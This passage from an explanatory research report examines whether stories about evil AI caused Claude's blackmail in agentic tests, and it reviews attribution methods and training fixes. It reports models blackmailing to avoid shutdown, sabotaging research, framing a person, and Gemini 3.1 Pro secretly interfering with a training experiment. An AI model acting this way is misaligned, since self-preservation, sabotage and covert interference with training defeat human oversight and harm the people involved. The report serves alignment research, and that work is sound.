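They now think gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test the model acted on its own and could use tools such as email. On their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They write that it "most likely" learned from science fiction how such an AI would act.

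Anthropic was less cautious on X, where it said it believed the original source of the blackmail behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*).

### The evidence for each part

The evidence that safety training had gaps is fairly good. Kutasov and colleagues trained the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of the harmful requests, the model's behavior in tests like the blackmail scenario improved somewhat faster. The model never needed the tools, so it helped just to make the training look more like the test.

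To test whether its later training rewarded misalignment, Anthropic ran a smaller version of that training on a Haiku-class model, its smallest type. Such rewards should have raised the misalignment rate, but it fell slightly and then leveled off. The run focused on alignment data, so it provides little evidence about whether training on coding or other skills generalized badly. Kutasov and colleagues nonetheless reject both explanations, partly because of similar runs that used only harmlessness training.

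Their evidence for a fallback to pretraining comes from changing the AI's name. In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. This suggests that the model had other habits to fall back on, but it doesn't identify which training texts those habits came from.

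The claim about science fiction has the least support. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs, then on general chat data. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained on the chat data alone. They don't describe removing stories about evil AI or scoring individual pretraining documents. They ran their experiments mainly on Sonnet and Haiku models, not Opus 4.

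Models from other developers behaved similarly. Fortune lists blackmail rates of 96 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Shared web text in the models' training data would explain this, but so would similar gaps in the developers' safety training, or the scenario itself, which was the same for every model.

The models' written reasoning is also consistent with another explanation. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model's reasoning is that blackmail is justified because a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing the goal in its instructions. Like the earlier assistant's request not to be shut down, this could be imitation of a story or actual planning. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acted.

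### Training that reduced the behavior

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of additional training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Safe conduct in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 15% |
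| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the data looks quite unlike the tests. In a final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite the data hardly helped, so the quality of the answers mattered much more than their subject.

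In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. This result is weaker evidence of good character for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

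### Why a remedy doesn't identify the source

In the four-number example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, and adding a 0 lowers it to 2.4. Adding a 0 to four 3s also lowers their mean from 3 to 2.4, so we can't tell from the remedy's success which numbers produced the original mean.

The success of a remedy doesn't show where the behavior came from. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whether the model had learned it from science fiction, crime novels or reasoning about its goals. The advice data contained no such stories and worked at least as well with far fewer tokens. Inferring the cause from that remedy would suggest that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little ethical advice.

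Adding and removing text can also have very different effects. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI reduced misalignment much less than adding documents about aligned AI did. The removal result is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's belief, but the models were much smaller and the filter removed far more than stories about evil AI.

Attribution would have to support the more specific claim that Opus 4 would have blackmailed less often if certain texts had been missing from pretraining and all its later training had stayed the same.

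### Influence that passes through later training

An ordinary influence function treats the model as the product of a single training stage. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this with a penalty:

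θ_ft = the θ that minimizes L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

Here θ_pt and θ_ft are the parameters after pretraining and fine-tuning, L_ft is the fine-tuning loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Extra weight on a pretraining document z moves θ_pt as in the usual formula. Differentiating the fine-tuning optimum shows how much of that movement survives. In this report's sign convention, the result is

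influence of z on f = −α ∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

where H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the two stages. Bao and colleagues leave out the factor α in front, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose pretraining on 1, 2, 3 and 6 gives θ = 3, and fine-tuning on the number 1 with α = 1 gives θ = 2. Without the 6, pretraining would give 2 and fine-tuning would give 1.5. Removing the 6 therefore shifts the pretrained model by −1 but the fine-tuned model by only −0.5. In general, a fraction α/(h + α) of the shift remains after fine-tuning, where h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the fine-tuning data doesn't constrain θ, h is zero and the whole shift remains. Anthropic explains the model's behavior in the same way, as shaped by pretraining where safety training didn't cover it.

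In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, fine-tuning moved the parameters by at most 8 percent of their overall size. The assumption is harder to justify for a frontier model, which goes through several later training stages, including long reinforcement learning.

They tested the method on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by checking whether it gave high ranks to sentences stating a fact. With little damping, it did better than single-stage influence functions and BM25. With more damping, it had little advantage over plain gradient products. They didn't retrain any model without the top-ranked documents.

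One example from a 3-billion-parameter model shows how hard attribution results are to interpret. The model generated the false claim that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article, among candidates chosen for similarity to the query, stated that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie made in 19th-century Japan. The article could still have strengthened the model's association between the cookies and China, but a reader looking for the source of the error would probably have dismissed it.

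Kutasov and colleagues offer more direct evidence that early training can have a lasting effect. They trained Haiku-class models on documents about Claude's constitution, and these models stayed ahead of the others throughout later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. They added these documents on purpose, but the result makes it more plausible that ordinary pretraining text could also affect the finished model.

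### Searching the whole pretraining corpus

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues could search only part of their corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method that scored all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) that an 8-billion-parameter model had seen in pretraining.

TrackStar computes each passage's gradient once and compresses it to 65,536 numbers. It corrects for curvature, reducing the weight of directions that many queries share, such as the wording of the question. It then scales every gradient to the same length so that long, irrelevant passages don't dominate. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes and can be reused for any later query. At the same passage length, storing gradients for OLMo 2 7B's 4 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 2,200 terabytes.

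Chang and colleagues tested the rankings on about 5,400 facts. Starting from the finished model, they took one extra training step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also checked how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact.

| Ranking method | Average change in probability | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten |
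|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11 points | 51.5% |
| BM25 | +0.83 points | 84.5% |
| Text embeddings | +0.54 points | 82.6% |
| Gradient product | +0.04 points | 1.5% |

The passages that stated a fact most clearly were often not the ones that affected the model most. Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved seemed unrelated to the fact, such as a podcast description that it ranked first for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

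The extra training step tests the reweighting claim at the end of training, not the removal claim. The difference matters for a common theme like the evil AI. TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting passages for the most frequent facts than for moderately frequent ones, partly because of errors in the data. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned the most frequent facts early, so passages about them had small gradients by the end. Stories about hostile AIs could get low scores for the same reason, even if they taught the model the pattern.

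A method that works on a small search may also fail on a large one. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK ranked supporting sentences fairly well among 300 candidates per fact, but it almost never put one in the top ten when searching 19.6 million sentences.

### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts. The influence formula assumes a fixed dataset, but removing an early rollout would change the model that generates all the later ones. Hu and colleagues proposed a local attribution framework for this setting in 2025. According to *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), their framework mainly suits tasks with an external environment and immediate rewards, such as controlling a robot. That paper instead applies attribution to language models, to filter out reasoning that may reach a correct answer by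 unsound steps.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that teach a model an unwanted behavior. He planted a harmless behavior in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He trained the model on a few supervised examples, then with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

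In an earlier, similar setup, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rollouts that received the bonus. The behavior fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing an equal number of random rollouts had no effect. The behavior therefore came from a definite group of examples, which a good method should be able to find. The next table shows the share of top-ranked rollouts that received the bonus in three training runs.

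| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The similarity scores are less impressive when compared with the second row, which uses no information about the behavior. The algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all the rewards are equal. The bonus made the rewards differ and so produced larger gradients. Both rankings found the steps where the model was learning something, but they did not show which rollouts taught it to write "QZXBT".

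Scoring rollouts individually gave unstable results. After Nautiyal controlled for each answer's fluency, one model's scores ranked an answer with the behavior above one without it 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a fresh sample of answers from the same model, the figure was 53 percent. Scoring individual words was more promising. In all three runs, the gradient on "QZXBT" itself pointed partly in the direction of the behavior, as long as he measured the behavior in the model's real answers.

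Developers can instead test whole training environments. Kutasov and colleagues mention training with and without a suspect environment as a simple example of how Anthropic now investigates such problems. This comparison uses retraining to measure the effect of a group of examples, and it could directly test for bad generalization. For the blackmail case, however, they describe no experiment that removes coding or other capability environments.

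### A theme with no small set of documents

Even a perfect ranking of documents might not settle Anthropic's claim. Depictions of hostile AIs appear in novels, film reviews, forum posts and essays about AI safety, so their influence may be as hard to filter out as the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied in Olmo 3.

The relevant theme may also be broader than AI. Vetter and colleagues used features to find web documents linked to misaligned characters, and these documents often involved villains and domination, though for some features no single topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents. Such features can have large effects. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature for a "harmful" or "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Blackmail is a common crime in stories about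 people, so Claude could have learned it without reading about evil AIs.

For a theme this broad, the best available method is to remove the whole theme and train again, as Tice and colleagues did. Testing Anthropic's claim would take at least four versions of the pretraining data: the full data, the data without texts about hostile AIs, the data without texts about human blackmailers and villains, and the data with an equal amount of random text removed. A model trained on each version would then need the same later training before the blackmail test. Attribution could help researchers decide which texts belong to each theme. A large laboratory could afford this with models as small as the ones Tice and colleagues used, although such models might not be capable enough to carry out the blackmail.

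### What laboratories report using

Anthropic scaled up influence functions in 2023, but neither of its posts about the blackmail describes using them on a production model. Anthropic based its explanation on the effects of changing the training and the test prompts. Google DeepMind's experiments on the sources of Gemini's behavior, described earlier, also changed the training, by replacing groups of training answers.

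*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving Anthropic, describes new failures in simulated workplaces. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment and secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues judge why a model acted as it did by considering what it seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behavior changed in similar runs. This can help distinguish a mistake from deliberate sabotage, but it doesn't trace either to training data.

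Laboratories may use attribution internally without publishing the results, and outsiders can't run it themselves on a private model like Claude.
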